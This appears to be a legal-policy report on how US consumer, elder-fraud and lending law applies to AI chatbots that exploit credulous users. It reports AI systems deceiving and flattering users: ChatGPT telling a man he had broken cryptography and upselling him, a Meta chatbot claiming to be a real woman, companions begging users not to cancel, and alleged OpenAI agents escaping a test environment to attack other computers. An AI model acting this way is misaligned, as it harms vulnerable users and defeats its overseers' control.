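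But the same statement excludes most purely emotional harm, so an enforcer would need to show financial loss or damage to health. The provider would then argue that users can avoid the injury by closing the app. The enforcer could reply that a sales tactic can itself obstruct free choice, which is why the FTC developed the doctrine. That reply is stronger against a companion that remembers a user's bereavement and brings it up whenever he tries to cancel than against one that begs him once to stay. The third condition is even harder to meet, because many people enjoy these products and the FTC would have to weigh their enjoyment against the harm to a minority.

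Some states have less demanding tests. In Florida, a practice is unfair if it offends established public policy and is immoral, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious to consumers, so a court there can consider the seller's behaviour more directly. A separate federal standard covers "abusive" conduct in consumer finance, but it doesn't apply to an ordinary chatbot subscription.

### What the FTC has done about AI

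The FTC's AI cases so far have mostly concerned sellers who exaggerated what their products could do. The best known is DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay settled, agreeing to pay $193,000 and to warn past subscribers about the product's limits, and the FTC issued its final order in January 2025. The FTC didn't need to argue that DoNotPay's customers were especially vulnerable, because someone who is not a lawyer can't judge a legal document, so a sceptical customer was about as exposed as a trusting one.

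In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into chatbots that act as companions. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they test for harm and how they make money from engagement. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes the inquiry's subject as the effects on children. The FTC does not accuse anyone of breaking the law by opening this kind of inquiry, but its questions about revenue could produce evidence that researchers haven't been able to get.

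On 1 July 2026, the FTC proposed a *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). President Trump had ordered the agency to explain how Section 5 applies when state laws lead companies to alter their models' outputs. The proposal's main target is political, and the agency's announcement, FTC (2026), concentrates on companies that distort answers for undisclosed ideological ends, but the proposal's legal argument is much broader.

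The FTC argues that AI companies tell the public, expressly or by implication, that their systems try to give the best answer the technology allows. Users rely on this, and the FTC estimates that they accept more than 90% of outputs without checking, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026). The FTC therefore considers it reasonable for users to expect that nobody has secretly built the system to pursue another objective, and a company that steers it towards one without telling them is likely to be deceiving them. *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy*, a summary by the law firm Spencer Fane, adds that the company's motive doesn't matter, whether it is profit or politics.

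If the FTC applied this argument to commercial steering, it could help low-understanding users a good deal. A clear example would be an assistant that recommended a lender because the lender secretly paid for it. The borrower in Case B could use the argument if nobody had labelled the loan offer. Another example might be a provider that secretly trained its companion to prolong conversations. Most users presumably know that companies want them to come back, but they may not suspect that a companion they see as a friend asks "are you leaving already?" for that reason.

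The 90% figure matters most here because the FTC uses it to show that trusting a chatbot is normal, which makes that trust easier to call reasonable. Treating it as reasonable would move the law part of the way back towards its 1937 position. But the figure is weaker evidence of trust than it seems, because people may skip checking when a wrong answer would do little harm, as with a recipe, even if they don't believe the answer must be right.

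Sayyed (2026), writing for the think tank TechFreedom, objects that the FTC has assumed the implied promise instead of proving it. When an implied claim isn't evident from the words themselves, the Deception Statement requires outside evidence that reasonable consumers infer it. The objection is fair, but the FTC could meet it with a survey asking users what they think decides which product an assistant recommends.

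The proposal also has limits that matter to credulous users. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC would generally not object to hallucinations, because they come from the limits of the technology. The Italian authority, by contrast, pursued providers that failed to warn about hallucinations. The FTC's theory also concerns companies that design a system to pursue a hidden objective, whereas Williams and colleagues' model learned from ratings to encourage gullible users without anyone designing it to. The provider of such a model would argue that it had hidden nothing because it hadn't known about the behavior.

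The comment period closed on 31 July 2026. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed the document as a proposal at the end of August, and the FTC doesn't appear to have published a final version since. Even a final statement would only give the FTC's interpretation of Section 5, and a court could interpret it differently.

Victims may get little money from an FTC case. In *AMG Capital Management* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the provision the FTC had used for forty years to obtain refunds doesn't authorise them, and in its *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) the agency told the Senate that only Congress could fix this. Companies can still agree to refunds in a settlement, and some narrower statutes provide for them, including the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which requires online sellers to state subscription terms clearly and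 offer a simple way to cancel. The FTC used it against Amazon, which agreed in 2025 to pay $2.5 billion over how it signed people up for Prime and how hard it was to cancel. An AI companion that pleads with a user halfway through cancelling could raise a similar question about whether cancelling is simple enough.

### What the states allege about adults

The states have been much more aggressive. Most of their public statements are about children, but their complaints also include claims about adults. No court has yet decided whether those claims are true.

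The fullest account is in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which the state filed against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. Florida first alleges ordinary deception about reliability. OpenAI's advertisements showed ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business, and Altman promoted one model as a team of "Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". Florida alleges that the advertisements didn't mention that ChatGPT makes mistakes. It cites an international study in which AI chatbots got about 45% of questions about the news wrong in some way, although the study tested 2025 assistants. OpenAI could answer that nobody takes a boast like "Ph.D. level experts" literally, but the advertisements are harder to dismiss because they show particular tasks.

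The second theory concerns credulity more directly. Florida alleges that OpenAI makes money when ChatGPT agrees with people and draws them further into delusions, because longer conversations supply training data and lead users to buy more expensive subscriptions. Its main example is Allan Brooks, who had not finished high school and was talking to ChatGPT about mathematics. ChatGPT told him he was on the edge of a great discovery and needed the paid version to work out his theory, and he upgraded immediately. Over the following weeks it told him he had broken modern cryptography. When he asked whether it was role-playing, it said no. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later reviewed the conversations and found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

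This is the best evidence in any of the complaints that a provider earned money from an adult's false belief, though the sum was one subscription. Brooks's case is also a useful test of the reasonable-consumer standard. A mathematician would have seen through the claims at once, but Brooks did what the law expects of a reasonable person and asked whether they were true, and the product's answer was yes. A court could find that he behaved reasonably in the circumstances, given what he knew. Because he is Canadian, however, his case is evidence of how ChatGPT behaves but not of how much Floridians lost.

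Florida's third theory concerns feigned emotion. In its complaint, Florida objects to ChatGPT's use of "I", its imitation of sympathy and its description of itself as a friend, and lists false human emotions among the unfair practices. Florida points out that some users know they are talking to a machine but believe the machine is aware. A label that reads "this is an AI" doesn't correct that belief, and most laws on AI disclosure don't address it. But it would be difficult to prove that a chatbot's "I'm so glad you told me" is a factual claim about feelings and not a convention that most users recognize as such.

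Florida also argues that its statute covers free accounts because their users give OpenAI valuable data. The Italian authority had to stretch the idea of a transactional decision to reach the same result. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the state wants up to $10,000 for each violation, along with damages and OpenAI's profits from the conduct. *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, by the privacy organisation EPIC, adds that Florida wants the court to stop OpenAI from calling ChatGPT safe.

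In October 2026 eight more states sued OpenAI under their own consumer laws: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), they argue that OpenAI misled people into thinking it had adequately tested ChatGPT for safety. The claims most relevant to adults come from Iowa, which alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and pretends to be compassionate while preying on vulnerable people, according to WDBO's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026).

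OpenAI's public reply was mostly about teenagers. It cited its safeguards for them and said that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average. That average is weak evidence about the few people who talk to it for hours, who are the users in the complaints. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT reminds people to take breaks during long sessions. The allegations may all date from before August, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers, but that version would not have changed anything for adults.

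California sued OpenAI in November on different grounds. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns experimental AI agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environment and attacked other companies' computers. It alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public with assurances about its safeguards. The claim does not depend on credulity, because even an expert outside the company could not have checked those assurances.

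A separate investigation may matter more to users who understand little about AI assistants. ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users* reports that New York and California are leading a group of states in the investigation, and that New York has demanded OpenAI's documents on advertising, keeping users engaged and its dealings with older people. Those documents could show whether the company knew which users kept using its products and why.

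Individuals are suing as well. *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* (Redmond, 2026) describes a case brought for a 49-year-old Pennsylvania woman who says that long conversations with ChatGPT caused her severe psychiatric harm. Suits like hers usually rest on negligence and defective design, where the main question is whether the product was unreasonably dangerous. Those claims may fit someone who suffered a breakdown better than a law about misleading sales.

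### Character.AI before and during its bankruptcy

Character.AI let people talk to characters that other users had created, including some that presented themselves as psychologists or doctors. After Megan Garcia sued in 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, several states began investigating the company and found possible violations of consumer-protection and privacy law. In 2025 Texas opened its own investigation into whether Character.AI and Meta were passing chatbots off as mental-health tools. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, and Bloomberg Government calls its complaint a template for other states.

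A chatbot that claims to be a licensed therapist makes a false factual claim that matters to the user, so adults can rely on ordinary deception law. One company defended such a chatbot by saying that every chat carried a notice that the character wasn't real. The notice and the chatbot then contradicted each other, and a credulous or distressed user was more likely to believe the chatbot because it answered them.

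The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that 40 attorneys general then filed a notice with the court. They were worried about the company's store of private conversations, including adults' conversations about their mental health and relationships, and about a buyer reversing the company's voluntary restrictions for minors. The conversations record in detail who is lonely and who believes what, and a buyer could use them to improve the product or to find the people most likely to pay. In early December the company announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction, subject to court approval, and that users' data would go with it.

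Bankruptcy also limits what a state can achieve by suing a provider after the event, because any penalty it wins becomes one claim among those of the provider's other creditors.

### The free-speech defence

Providers' strongest defence is the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction. ICLE argues that choosing training data and setting rules for a model are editorial judgments, much like a newspaper's, that a chatbot's answers are expressive, and that users have a right to receive them. It relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), where the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts for its main feed as protected expression, and on lower-court rulings that protect search results. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three digital-rights groups, also argue that the First Amendment protects design choices, outputs and users' receipt of those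 outputs. The ACLU (2026), a civil-liberties organisation, argues that only some uses of AI models are protected speech.

Falsehood alone doesn't remove First Amendment protection. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. If a state treated a chatbot's wrong answer about history as an unfair practice, it would be punishing speech merely for being false, and would probably lose in court.

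The argument is much weaker for selling. Misleading commercial speech has no constitutional protection, and ICLE accepts that the FTC can act against false claims in AI companies' advertising. Cases are harder when the selling happens inside the conversation. When ChatGPT told Brooks that he needed the paid version, it was proposing a purchase, and it is hard to see why that message should have more protection than the same words in a banner ad. An AI companion's "please don't go" is further from an offer of sale, although it serves the same business purpose if the user is trying to cancel.

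In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida considered the defence in May 2025. She held that Character.AI could assert its users' right to receive speech, but declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She let nearly all the claims go forward, including one under the Florida statute that the state now uses against OpenAI. The question is still open, because this was an early ruling by one trial judge and the parties settled in January 2026, before an appeals court could review it.

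ICLE also argues that the market already punishes bad chatbots because dissatisfied users switch. It cites Google, which quickly corrected a chatbot after the public criticized its answers. That worked because many people could see that the answers were wrong. The man in Case A is satisfied with his companion, so competition gives its provider no reason to tell him the truth.

### Immunity, disclaimers and federal preemption

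Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for content that someone else provided, so a social network usually isn't responsible for its users' posts. It fits chatbots poorly, because it doesn't protect a company that helped to create the content, and the provider's own system writes the chatbot's replies. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the legislators who wrote Section 230, have both said that it shouldn't cover generative AI, and Character.AI didn't rely on it when it asked the judge to dismiss Garcia's suit. Providers may have a better claim to immunity where an advertiser wrote the message. In Case B, Section 230 might protect the assistant's provider from liability for a lender's false interest rate, but it should not protect the provider's own decision to present the advertisement as advice.

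Providers will most often argue in their defence that they warned everyone. ICLE collects these warnings. OpenAI states that accuracy "will never reach 100%" and tells users to evaluate answers. Anthropic tells users in its terms not to rely on an answer without independently confirming it. On this view, no reasonable consumer could think that a chatbot is always right.

That is a good answer to someone who complains only that a chatbot made a mistake, but not to someone who relied on a specific promise, because a general warning about errors doesn't tell a buyer that the advertised feature doesn't exist. The FTC's proposed statement would also require disclosures prominent enough to change what users expect, and fine print would not be enough. Reed Smith (2026), another law firm, notes that the FTC expects companies to repeat these disclosures. If users really do accept more than 90% of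 answers unchecked, either the warnings aren't working, which would help the states, or people don't think they need to follow them for most questions. A provider's own research could settle which it is.

Finally, providers may argue that federal law overrides the states' rules. The FTC's proposal partly supports them. It describes a state law that forces a company to deceive its customers as impliedly preempted, and names Colorado's AI Act as a possible example. ICLE dislikes much state regulation of AI but still thinks the argument fails. It knows of no state AI law that makes it impossible to comply with the FTC Act, and courts have never held that the Act leaves no room for state consumer law. The argument would be even weaker against the suits over ChatGPT, because the states are enforcing bans on deception much like the FTC's. Congress could override the states' rules by statute, and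 36 attorneys general wrote to it in November 2025 to oppose a moratorium on state laws regulating AI. As a precaution, Florida stated in its complaint that it makes no federal claim.

### Case C under American law

If the sales page in Case C promised that the premium tier checked medical facts, the buyer's case would resemble the one against DoNotPay. The claim is express and about health, so the FTC would presume it mattered to buyers and would expect the provider to have had sound scientific evidence before making it. Good scores on a medical exam might not be enough. Florida cites a 2026 study in which ordinary people who used AI chatbots were no better at working out what was wrong with them than people who did not. A provider that advertised help for patients would need evidence about patients using the product.

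If the page promised only "more reliable answers", an enforcer would have to show that buyers read a fact-checking claim into it. On this point the US test favors the credulous user more than the EU's does. It could be enough for a survey to show that a fifth of reasonable customers took the phrase to mean that something checks the medical facts. The provider would cite its warning that answers may contain errors. Its best argument would be that "more reliable" is true and that the user inferred the fact-checking himself.

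The rule on particular groups could help if the provider had aimed the premium tier at people with chronic illnesses, because the FTC would then ask how a reasonable patient would read the page. He isn't ill, so he would benefit only indirectly, from an order that stopped the advertisement. If only unusually trusting readers drew his conclusion, he would lose today, though he would probably have won in 1944.

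Even if he is right, he may not get his money back. The FTC could stop the provider from making the claim and negotiate refunds, but it couldn't count on a court to order them. His state's attorney general could ask for restitution under state law, and he could probably sue under it himself. For a subscription of $20 a month, few lawyers would take his case on its own, and the provider's terms may require arbitration and forbid him to join a class action.

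## What can be borrowed from elder-fraud law?

The man in Case A has some legal protection that younger users lack because he is old. US legislators have passed many laws against the exploitation of older people. Some let courts undo transactions made under undue influence, others raise the penalties, and others enlist banks and brokers to stop suspicious payments. Nearly all of these laws were written with a thief in mind, such as a caller pretending to work for the victim's bank, and a companion app that charges a customer's card every month doesn't much resemble one.

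### What older people lose

The FTC must report to Congress every year on fraud against people aged 60 and over. People in this age group reported losing about $3 billion to the FTC in 2025, up from $2.4 billion in 2024 and $600 million in 2020 (Rijo, 2026, *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers internet crime, puts the same age group's losses for the year at $7.7 billion. Adding the two totals would count some losses twice, because some victims complain to both agencies.

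Most victims do not report the fraud, so the FTC estimates the true loss at between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion. The range is this wide mostly because so little is known about unreported fraud.

The 6% of older victims who lost $100,000 or more in 2025 account for 70% of the money reported lost, according to Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026). Most reported losses are under $1,000, according to Money Talks News' *Scam Losses Topped $3 Billion for Americans 60 and Older* (2026).

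None of this proves that older people are more gullible. Baby boomers have more to lose because they hold about half of US wealth, according to Novak's (2026) *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting*. The FTC found that in 2018 older adults were the least likely to report losing money to fraud, although their typical loss was larger, according to Advertising Law Updates' *FTC Says Protecting Older Americans is One of Its "Top Priorities"*. The type of fraud also matters, since people over 60 were five times as likely as younger adults to report losing money to tech-support scams in 2024, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says*.

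Senators Rick Scott and Kirsten Gillibrand, who lead the Senate Special Committee on Aging (2026), also made a biological argument in a February 2026 letter to the FTC. Ageing shrinks parts of the brain used for learning, memory and emotional control, and some older people develop dementia or process information more slowly. The senators also cite research suggesting that the part of the brain where doubt arises changes with age. About a third of older adults feel socially isolated, which may make a chatbot's company more attractive. The senators add that older people are less confident that they can recognise a scam, but this could protect them, since someone who distrusts their own judgment may ask a relative before paying.

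These are averages, and many 75-year-olds have none of these problems. The man whose case prompted much of the letter had several.

### A retiree and a Meta chatbot

Thongbue Wongbandue was a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey. After a stroke in 2017 his mind declined, and he came to depend on Facebook for most of his social life, according to Longreads. On Facebook Messenger he began talking to "Big sis Billie", a chatbot Meta had developed from an earlier character made with Kendall Jenner. In romantic chats, the chatbot repeatedly assured him it was a real woman, invited him to its apartment and gave him an address, according to Reuters' *Love, lies, and AI* (2025). IBTimes UK's *Who Is 'Big Sis Billie'?* mentions disclaimers.

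On 25 March 2025 he packed a suitcase and hurried out in the dark to catch a train to New York. He fell on the way and died three days later, according to the timeline in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1180* (2025).

His case shows that someone can mistake a chatbot for a person, which a reader might doubt from Case A alone. The disclaimers evidently didn't correct his belief. In most ways he was easier to protect than the man in Case A, because he had a recognised impairment and the chatbot made an outright false statement.

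Elder-fraud law would still have done little for him. He seems to have paid Meta nothing, so a court would have had no payment to reverse and no financial loss to multiply when setting damages. A claim over his death would more naturally rest on negligence or defective design.

Senators Scott and Gillibrand asked the FTC to extend its inquiry into AI companions to older and disabled people. They had noticed that the agency's questions to companies divided users into children, teenagers, young adults and "users age twenty-five or older". A company could therefore answer in full without distinguishing a graduate student from a 76-year-old man who had had a stroke. The senators did not ask for restrictions on older users, and wrote that they respect older adults' autonomy. They noted that 55% of people over 50 in a recent poll had used AI by voice or text.

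### Criminals and companies

The same letter asks about a different problem, criminals who use AI to cheat older people. Wongbandue's wife feared he had fallen for an online scam and never imagined that the "woman" belonged to Facebook's parent company, according to Thai Examiner (2025). The FBI links $352 million of older people's 2025 losses to AI-related scams, according to AARP's *New FBI Report*. That is less than 5% of their total losses, though victims can't always tell when a scammer has used AI.

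If a criminal runs a romance scam through a chatbot, existing law covers it well. He has lied on purpose to get money, and it doesn't matter whether he or a machine typed the messages. In practice, though, the law is hard to enforce because he is hard to find.

An AI provider is easy to find, but it is much harder to prove that it committed fraud. It sells a real product under its own name, and the false statement may be one that no employee wrote or read. Prosecutors in a fraud case must prove intent to deceive. With a companion app, they could usually show only that the company chose a design likely to mislead people and kept it because it made money.

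The FTC's work for older people includes cases against ordinary companies. The FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025) describes its case against Gravity Defyer, which advertised "clinically proven" pain-relieving shoes to people with arthritis. The FTC said the company lacked the evidence, and the owner agreed to a $175,000 penalty. In another case, the buyers of an unproven stem-cell treatment were almost all elderly or disabled, and a court ordered the sellers to pay more than $5.1 million. But in both cases the FTC relied on general deception law. The customers' age helps explain why the agency cared, but the FTC didn't have to prove it. The agency generally doesn't know how old the victims in its cases are.

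### Undue influence

Undue influence is an old ground for setting aside a will or a gift, and it doesn't require a lie. California's Probate Code used the term for both without defining it, which led the San Francisco court to study the subject (Quinn, Goldman and colleagues, *Undue Influence*, 2010). The legislature later defined the term in AB 140 (LegiScan, *CA AB140*, 2013) and linked the definition to the state's law on the financial abuse of dependent adults and people aged 65 and over.

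Under that definition, undue influence is "excessive persuasion" that overcomes a person's free will, causes them to do something or not do it, and "results in inequity". FindLaw's *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code* sets out four factors that a court must consider:

1. The victim's vulnerability. The evidence can include illness, age, education, emotional distress, isolation and dependency, as well as whether the influencer knew or should have known about the weakness.
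2. The influencer's apparent authority, for example as a relative, carer, spiritual adviser or expert.
3. The tactics. Examples are controlling the victim's access to information or to other people, acting in haste or secrecy, and using affection.
4. The fairness of the result. A court can compare what the victim paid with what he got in return, and ask whether he departed from his earlier intentions or habits.

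According to *Undue Influence* (Quinn and Heisler, 2019), a training presentation for elder-abuse investigators, no factor outweighs the others and a judge can find undue influence without all four. The fourth factor differs a little because inequity is part of the definition, so a claim would be hard to win if the result was fair. Under the statute, an unfair result also isn't enough by itself.

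The UCPD also uses the phrase "undue influence", but defines it as exploiting a position of power to apply pressure. In California, power over the victim is only one factor the judge weighs. Courts there also look at the individual, so a credulous man can still win even if the average person of his age would have known better.

### Case A, factor by factor

Suppose the man in Case A lives in California and pays $20 a month.

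Vulnerability is probably the easiest factor for him to prove. He is old, and if the companion has become his main company, he is also isolated and dependent. The list doesn't include credulity, but it is open-ended and already includes education. The provider would reply that it knew nothing about him. This would weaken his case but not end it, because the provider's knowledge is only part of the evidence on this factor, and it also counts if the provider should have known.

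The case for apparent authority is weaker. A companion that poses as a nurse or a financial expert fits the statute's examples closely, but this one poses as a friend. His lawyer would argue that a trusted friend can have as much influence as a relative. The legislature also can't have considered a case in which the authority belongs to a character who doesn't exist and the money goes to a company he may never think about.

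The statute's reference to affection as a tactic applies readily to companion apps. Human carers and suitors who exploit older people often begin by being kind to them. If a companion app also told an older user that his children didn't understand him, or begged him not to cancel, he would have a good argument under the statute. But the provider also sells affection, so a court would have to distinguish the warmth a customer has paid for from warmth used to make him pay. That is easier if he doesn't know the warmth is simulated, because then he never chose to buy a simulation.

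He would probably lose on whether the result was inequitable. He pays what every other subscriber pays, and many of them think the price is fair. His lawyer could argue that he thought he was buying a relationship with a person and got nothing of the kind. I think that argument is ethically right, but a judge might well be reluctant to call a $20 subscription inequitable when the customer enjoyed it every evening. The case would be different if, after years of careful spending, he had moved from the subscription to $600 a month of virtual gifts, because the statute expressly allows a court to consider that kind of change.

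Undue influence suits him better than deception law in one respect, because it doesn't require a false belief. Even if he would go on paying after learning the truth, he could argue that months of simulated devotion had overcome his will. California also makes a defendant who is liable for elder financial abuse pay the victim's legal fees, which would make it easier to find a lawyer for a claim worth a few hundred dollars.

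### Heavier penalties

Another approach is to leave the definition of the wrong alone and punish it more severely when the victim is old. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3345* gives the Californian rule. In cases about unfair or deceptive practices against senior citizens, disabled people or veterans, a court can award up to three times the normal penalty if it finds at least one of three things:

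- the defendant knew or should have known that its conduct was directed at such people;
- they lost a home, a job or source of income, or a substantial part of their retirement savings, benefits or other essential assets;
- they were substantially more vulnerable to the conduct than other people, and suffered substantial physical, emotional or economic damage.

A companion app that advertised to everyone might not meet the first test, and $20 a month is not a substantial part of most people's savings. The third test is the most promising because it includes emotional damage, which the FTC mostly has to leave out when deciding whether a practice is unfair. A man who learned after three years that his closest friend was a program might well be able to show such damage.

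Even then, he might have no award that a court could multiply. In *Clark v. Superior Court* (2010), older customers alleged that an insurer had deceived them into buying annuities with high commissions and large penalties for early withdrawal. They sued under California's unfair competition law and asked for three times their money back. The California Supreme Court refused because the rule that allows tripling applies only to remedies that punish or deter, and restitution just returns what the customer paid. Private claimants under the unfair competition law can recover only restitution, according to Gordon Rees' *Clark v. Superior Court*, a law firm's summary. A second statute offers older consumers an extra award, but only for "substantial" damage, according to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1780*.

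A penalty that doesn't depend on the loss works better when payments are small. Under Justia's *2018 California Code* (2018), a company that commits unfair competition against older or disabled people may owe up to $2,500 per violation on top of the usual civil penalty. If a court counted one violation for each of 10,000 older subscribers, the maximum additional penalty would be $25 million, even if each subscriber had lost only $20. That could deter the provider, although the subscribers wouldn't receive the money.

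Federal law allows up to ten extra years in prison for telemarketing or email-marketing fraud if the offender targeted people over 55 or had ten or more victims over that age. Federal sentencing guidelines also recommend a longer sentence if the defendant knew or should have known that a victim was unusually vulnerable because of age or health, or was "otherwise particularly susceptible to the criminal conduct". Credulity could fall under that last phrase, which is wider than the grounds in most consumer statutes. But a judge considers this enhancement only after a conviction, so it is irrelevant to a provider that never meant to defraud anyone.

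### Asking someone else to check

The newest elder-fraud rules target the bank or broker that handles the victim's money. Some states require staff at these firms to report suspected exploitation. Staff used to worry that a customer would sue them for breaching confidentiality, so Congress passed the Senior Safe Act in 2018. It protects financial firms and certain trained employees from liability if they report suspected exploitation of someone aged 65 or over to the authorities, in good faith and with reasonable care, but it doesn't require them to report.

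FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), goes further in protecting customers aged 65 and over and younger adults with impairments. Brokers must try to get the name of a "trusted contact" they can call if they suspect fraud, and they may place a temporary hold on a suspicious transaction. The hold lasts 15 business days, and the firm can extend it to 25 and then to 55, as Bressler's *FINRA proposes rule changes designed to help member firms combat financial exploitation* describes.

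FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026) proposed raising the maximum hold from 55 business days to 145. FINRA has since asked the SEC to approve changes that include a separate, shorter delay for suspected fraud, known as the "speed bump". It also wants to let firms call a trusted contact an "emergency contact", a term customers may find easier to understand. Only 42% of investors have named a trusted contact, and nearly half of the rest would do so if asked, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days*. An AI provider could ask users to name one at sign-up, at almost no cost.

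Holds would be much less useful in Case A. A broker can notice that a customer who has never withdrawn more than $2,000 suddenly wants to send $90,000 abroad. The man's bank sees a $20 charge from a well-known company on the third of every month, as it would for a satisfied customer. Holds are a sensible response to a problem in which 6% of victims lose 70% of the money, but they would catch almost none of the small, regular payments that bring in most of a subscription business's revenue.

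The broker is also a third party, whereas the provider in Case A is the one taking the money. A broker that delays a transfer to a swindler protects an account that earns it fees. If a provider warned the man's daughter that he seemed to think his companion was human, it would probably lose a subscriber. Immunity like the Senior Safe Act's would encourage providers that already wanted to give such a warning, but would make no difference to the others.

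A provider is more like a broker when someone else uses its system to commit the fraud. The FTC accused Walmart of knowingly letting scammers collect victims' money through its in-store transfer service. In 2025 Walmart paid $10 million and agreed not to process any transfer that it knew, or deliberately avoided knowing, was the result of fraud. If a criminal uses a model to pose as a victim's girlfriend, the model's provider could face a similar duty to detect and stop the fraud.

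Some version of the trusted contact might still have helped Wongbandue, since his wife was worried and didn't know whom he was going to meet. The chatbot could have stopped the role-play when he asked whether it was real or started planning a journey, and Meta could have offered to contact someone he had chosen. Many adults would hate an app telling their family about a romantic conversation, so users would have to choose the contact in advance and know what might trigger a call. But people who don't think they need protection would be the least likely to sign up.

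### Where to draw the age line

Elder-fraud law uses age because age is easy to check, but the threshold varies. The FTC counts people from 60, California and FINRA from 65, and the federal telemarketing law over 55. A 62-year-old therefore counts as an older adult in the FTC's statistics but is too young for California's trebled penalties unless they are disabled or a veteran.

Any age threshold for AI assistants would cover many people who understand them well and leave out many who don't. Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT persuaded that he had broken modern cryptography, and the buyer in Case C would have gained nothing from these rules unless they were old enough. Providers would also have to find out how old their customers are, and might make the product worse for everyone over 65 or refuse to serve them.

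California's definition of undue influence is easier to separate from age. The Probate Code version applies to adults generally, and even in the elder-abuse law age is only one kind of evidence of vulnerability. A legislature could extend the four factors to consumer contracts, so that a lonely man of 40 could use them against a companion app. Providers would object that they couldn't predict which subscriptions a judge would undo, and with four factors of equal weight their objection would be reasonable. The legislature could reduce that uncertainty by listing the tactics that count, such as pleading with a customer who is trying to cancel or assuring him that the companion is human.

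## What does payday-lending law say about profiting from misunderstanding?

Elder-fraud law does little about the $20 that the man in Case A pays each month, because the sum is small and he agreed to it. Payday lenders also charge small sums that customers agree to, and US regulators have argued for more than a decade about when those lenders break the law. Much of the argument concerns customers who misjudge how long they will keep paying, as someone who signs up for an AI companion might.

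### A $300 loan that costs $405

A payday loan is a small loan due in a single payment, usually on the borrower's next payday. Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, put the typical charge at $15 per $100 for two weeks. Someone who borrows $300 owes $345 two weeks later. A year has about 26 two-week periods, so the annual rate is roughly 391%.

The annual rate matters mainly to borrowers who can't find $345 by the first payday, since those who repay then pay only one $45 fee. A borrower who can't find the money can often pay just the fee and owe the $300 for another two weeks, or repay the loan and take out a new one, which costs the same. If she renews the loan eight times, she pays nine fees over 18 weeks, a total of $405, and still owes the $300.

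The lender earns as much from this borrower as from nine customers who repay on time, and it doesn't have to lie to her. If she expected to pay $45, then $360 of the lender's income from her came from her mistaken prediction. If she knew from the start that she would need 18 weeks, the lender earned the same amount from someone who understood the deal, and its accounts would look the same.

### What makes a practice "abusive"

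After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress decided that the bans on unfair and deceptive practices hadn't been enough. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 it added a ban on abusive practices in consumer finance, and it created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) to enforce the ban alongside other authorities, including the states. A practice is abusive if it materially interferes with a consumer's ability to understand the terms of a financial product. It is also abusive if it takes unreasonable advantage of any of these:

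- the consumer's lack of understanding of the product's material risks, costs or conditions;
- the consumer's inability to protect their own interests in choosing or using it;
- the consumer's reasonable reliance on the company to act in their interests.

The most detailed official reading of these words is the CFPB's 2023 *Policy Statement on Abusive Acts or Practices*. On that reading, a company can break the law without making any false statement, because it doesn't matter how the misunderstanding arose. The misunderstanding doesn't have to be reasonable, and a practice can be abusive towards some people even if everyone else understands the product. Unlike a claim of unfairness, a claim of abuse doesn't require proof of substantial injury.

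This would help credulous people more than ordinary deception law does, because a credulous borrower's misunderstanding would count as much as anyone else's.

The word "unreasonable" is difficult to apply. The CFPB suggested asking, among other things, whether the company would have gained as much if the customer had understood, and it regarded any extra gain as a windfall. It also thought companies should generally not benefit from their customers' failure or be indifferent to it. Congress had been thinking of mortgage lenders who made loans that people couldn't repay and then sold them to investors.

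The agency's argument was weaker on how to prove a misunderstanding. Besides complaints and testimony, it would have generally allowed the inference that people who accepted a deal with serious costs and little benefit didn't understand it. But people knowingly accept bad deals when they are desperate. The borrower in Case B may understand the loan and still prefer it to losing her home.

BPI (2023), a banking trade group, argued that the CFPB had read "lack of understanding" far more broadly than the statute allows, and that complexity alone should not make a product abusive if the company has properly disclosed the terms.

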